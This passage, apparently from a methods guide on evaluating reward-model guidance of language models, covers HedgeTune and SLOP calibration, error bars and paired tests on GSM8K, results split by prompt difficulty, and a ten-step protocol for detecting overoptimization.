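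Reporting only the best setting sometimes favors the competing method. In their experiments with gold reward models, Zhou and colleagues ran chunk-level beam search at one fixed setting but reported adding logits at the best of five weights, and they mention no separate validation prompts. So beam search's lead on summaries is, if anything, understated, while the lead for adding logits on film reviews may be slightly overstated. Huang and colleagues did the opposite, comparing their own method at its best setting with best-of-n at a fixed n.

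### Tuning on a small gold-labelled sample

Guidance strength has to come from somewhere, and a small sample with gold scores is a reasonable source. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, uses such a sample to find the peak:

1. Score a set of unguided responses with both the proxy and the gold signal.
2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile u, from 0 to 1.
3. Find the n at which a small increase in n would neither raise nor lower the average gold reward.
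4. Round n to a whole number.

For best-of-n, step 3 means solving

integral from 0 to 1 of gold(u) × (1 + n × ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

With gold(u) = u − 0.8u²⁰, the solution is n = 5.3, the same peak as before. HedgeTune can also set λ in soft best-of-n, and it has a version for best-of-Poisson, a method Khalaf and colleagues introduced that picks the number of samples at random, with a chosen average.

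The equation holds at a minimum of the gold curve as well as at a maximum. If the curve falls and then rises, the equation's only solution is the worst setting. Khalaf and colleagues rely on their theorem that the curve turns at most once, but the theorem needs an extra condition. A simple safeguard is to compare the gold reward at the solution with the rewards at n = 1 and at the largest n.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, by Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), extends the idea to several guides using a "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool" (SLOP). The base model writes n candidates, and several models score each one. SLOP computes a weighted sum of each candidate's scores, then either picks the candidate with the highest sum or draws one at random, favoring high sums. An optimizer adjusts the weights to maximize the gold reward on the calibration sample. The weights then stay fixed, and the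 method requires no more gold labels.

Weights can be negative, so a guide that is reliably wrong can still be used. The researchers tested this on multiple-choice science questions with images, using artificial guides with known accuracy. When a guide was right less than about 40 percent of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, the best weight was negative. A version restricted to weights of zero or more, which they describe as essentially HedgeTune, gave such guides a weight of zero.

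The GSM8K experiment used 200 test questions to calibrate four weights and the other 1,119 to measure accuracy. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over n from 20 to 200, with SLOP picking the highest total.

| Base model | Unguided | Best-of-n | SLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

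The best-of-n column shows the best result from five scoring rules for each base model, and this selection again favors best-of-n. The large gains in the first three rows come partly from Phi-3.5-mini, which is stronger than the models it guides. Only the last row resembles a small model guiding a larger one, and there both methods gain about 3 points.

HedgeTune and SLOP both need separate test data because they choose the setting that scores best on the calibration sample, and that setting may have scored best partly by luck. With 200 questions and about 80 percent accuracy, the difference between two settings typically has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the chosen setting can do much worse on new questions than it did in calibration. SLOP can fit chance patterns more easily than HedgeTune because it adjusts several weights instead of one.

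### How large a difference chance can produce

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems. At 80 percent accuracy, the standard error of a score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,319)

or 1.1 points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, so two equally good systems can easily differ by up to 3 points by chance.

That calculation treats the two systems as if they had answered different questions. When they answer the same ones, a paired test is more precise, because both systems tend to find the same questions hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference on each question and computing the standard error from those differences. In this invented example, guidance lowers the number of correct answers from 1,055 to 1,020:

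| | Guided right | Guided wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided right | 960 | 95 |
| Unguided wrong | 60 | 204 |

Accuracy falls by 2.7 points. An unpaired test gives a standard error of 1.6 points, so the fall could be due to chance. A paired test compares the two systems question by question, so the 1,164 questions on which they agree add almost no noise. Its standard error is 0.9 points, and the fall is nearly three times that.

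Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. By this rule, when models score around 80 percent on GSM8K, a difference of up to about 2.2 points could be due to chance.

Sampling several answers per question reduces the noise further. Wang calculates that for a model with 50 percent accuracy on HumanEval's 164 problems, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test, 8 in a paired test, and 2 to 4 in a paired test that averages many answers. Lowering the sampling temperature also makes answers more consistent, but Miller advises against it because it changes the model's behavior. In a guidance study, it would also give best-of-n less varied candidates.

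Several answers to one question, or several versions of it, don't count as separate questions. Miller's example is MGSM, which repeats each math problem in several languages. Treating the translations as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping them by problem gave 1.62. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

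Huang and colleagues' results show how much the number of questions affects the precision of an estimate. Under OASST, Phi-3-Mini lost 5.61 percent of its accuracy on both GSM8K and MMLU, but the 95 percent interval runs from −7.8 to −3.4 percent on GSM8K and from −16.4 to +5.2 percent on the roughly 200 MMLU questions. Matching the GSM8K precision would take about 4,700 questions like those from MMLU.

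Before starting a study, researchers can use *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, to calculate how many questions they need for an 80 percent chance of detecting a given difference. For a fall in accuracy from 80 to 78 percent, the standard formula without pairing gives about 6,500 questions. Wang's rule for paired tests gives about 3,100, which is still more than twice the size of GSM8K's test set.

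A non-significant drop in score in a smaller study is therefore weak evidence that guidance is harmless. To support a claim of harmlessness, researchers can decide in advance how large a loss would matter, say 2 points, and require the whole confidence interval for the change in score to lie above −2.

### What an average over prompts hides

Guidance can help on easy prompts and harm on hard ones, as in this invented example:

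| | Share of prompts | Unguided | Guided | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 85% | 91% | +6 |
| Hard | 30% | 30% | 20% | −10 |
| All | 100% | 68.5% | 69.7% | +1.2 |

The overall score rises slightly, although a user who mostly asks hard questions would be better off without the guide. The reverse can also happen. With the PaLM 2 model, wider beam search did harm on the easiest problems. A study should therefore report results by difficulty, along with the share of prompts on which guidance made the answer worse.

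Sorting prompts by difficulty can create a false effect when the same unguided answers are used to sort the prompts and to measure the change. Suppose the base model has a 50 percent chance of answering each question correctly, and a researcher calls a question easy if its one unguided answer was right and hard if it was wrong. Unguided accuracy is then 100 percent on the easy questions and 0 percent on the hard ones. A guide with no effect scores 50 percent on both, so it seems to lower accuracy on easy questions and raise it on hard ones. Sorting by one set of unguided answers and measuring the change against another set avoids this.

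Prompt-level results require many answers per prompt, because a single right or wrong answer is weak evidence about either system. For best-of-n, a pool of responses already provides these answers.

### Checks on the text itself

Some failures are visible in the text without any gold signal. At each guidance strength, a study can record:

- the average length of the responses and the share cut off at the token limit;
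- repetition, such as the share of four-word sequences that occur more than once in a response;
- diversity, such as how many responses to different prompts share the same opening words.

A change in these numbers isn't necessarily a failure, but a sharp change shows which outputs someone should read.

Length seems to explain part of Zhou and colleagues' results with the Tulu guide. Adding logits raised Llama-2-7B-chat's raw win rate from 10.3 to 11.6 percent but left the length-controlled rate at 10.1. Tuning had changed the guide in a similar way, raising its raw win rate from 5.4 to 8.1 percent while its length-controlled rate hardly moved. Probably tuning taught the guide to write longer answers, and guidance led Llama-2-7B-chat to do the same. The models' average answer lengths would show whether this happened.

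Their sample outputs also show why it helps to read the generated text. Two GPT-2 models of different sizes continued a film review that began "While I don't consider myself". Unguided, one wrote about horror and the other about the boxer Mayweather. With added logits at α = 4, both continued with "a great comedy fan, I do enjoy a good comedy". The gold reward rose from 1.96 to 4.85 for one model and from 0.49 to 5.29 for the other. One prompt can't show how common this is, but a classifier that scores only how positive a review sounds would not detect the loss of variety.

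Outputs at the highest guidance strength are the most worth reading, because failures should be most obvious there. Mixing them with unguided outputs and hiding the labels keeps readers from finding only what they expect. If readers find no serious faults in fifty outputs, the true rate of serious faults could still be up to about 6 percent.

### A protocol for one guide and one base model

Suppose a small reward model guides a large language model by best-of-n on math problems with known answers. The following design would detect most of the failures described here.

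1. Before generating anything, write down the gold signal, the range of n, the comparisons that will decide the result and the smallest loss that matters, here 2 points.
2. Set aside 200 problems for calibration and 3,000 for testing, all newer than the models' training data if possible. Keep variants of the same problem together.
3. Test the measuring procedure, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does for changes in models' behavior. Compare two sets of unguided answers, which should not differ by more than chance. Then use a deliberately flawed guide, such as one that reverses the ranking of the best 5 percent of answers, and confirm that the procedure finds the decline.
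4. Draw 4,096 answers to each calibration problem. Plot proxy reward and accuracy against KL divergence up to n = 2,048, or 6.6 nats. If accuracy is still rising at the end, extend the range or report that the study found no peak.
5. Choose the n with the highest accuracy, and a second n about 16 times as large. Don't change either afterwards.
6. Run both settings and the unguided model on the test problems, averaging over many answers per problem. Compare the chosen n with no guidance to see whether guidance helps, the larger n with the chosen n to detect overoptimization, and the larger n with no guidance to detect degradation.
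7. Use paired tests that treat each problem, with its variants, as one unit, and correct for making three comparisons. *evalci* offers Holm's method, in which the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05.
8. Report the results by difficulty, using a separate set of unguided answers to sort the problems, and give the share of problems on which each setting did worse than no guidance.
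9. Record length, repetition and diversity at every n, and have someone read 50 answers from the larger n mixed with 50 unguided ones.
10. Publish the results for every problem and every n tested, including the settings that did badly.

The same steps work for token-level guidance, with weights such as α = 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 in place of n, though each weight needs its own generated answers. For open-ended prompts, a judge replaces the answer key, and people need to label a sample of its comparisons at each strength tested.
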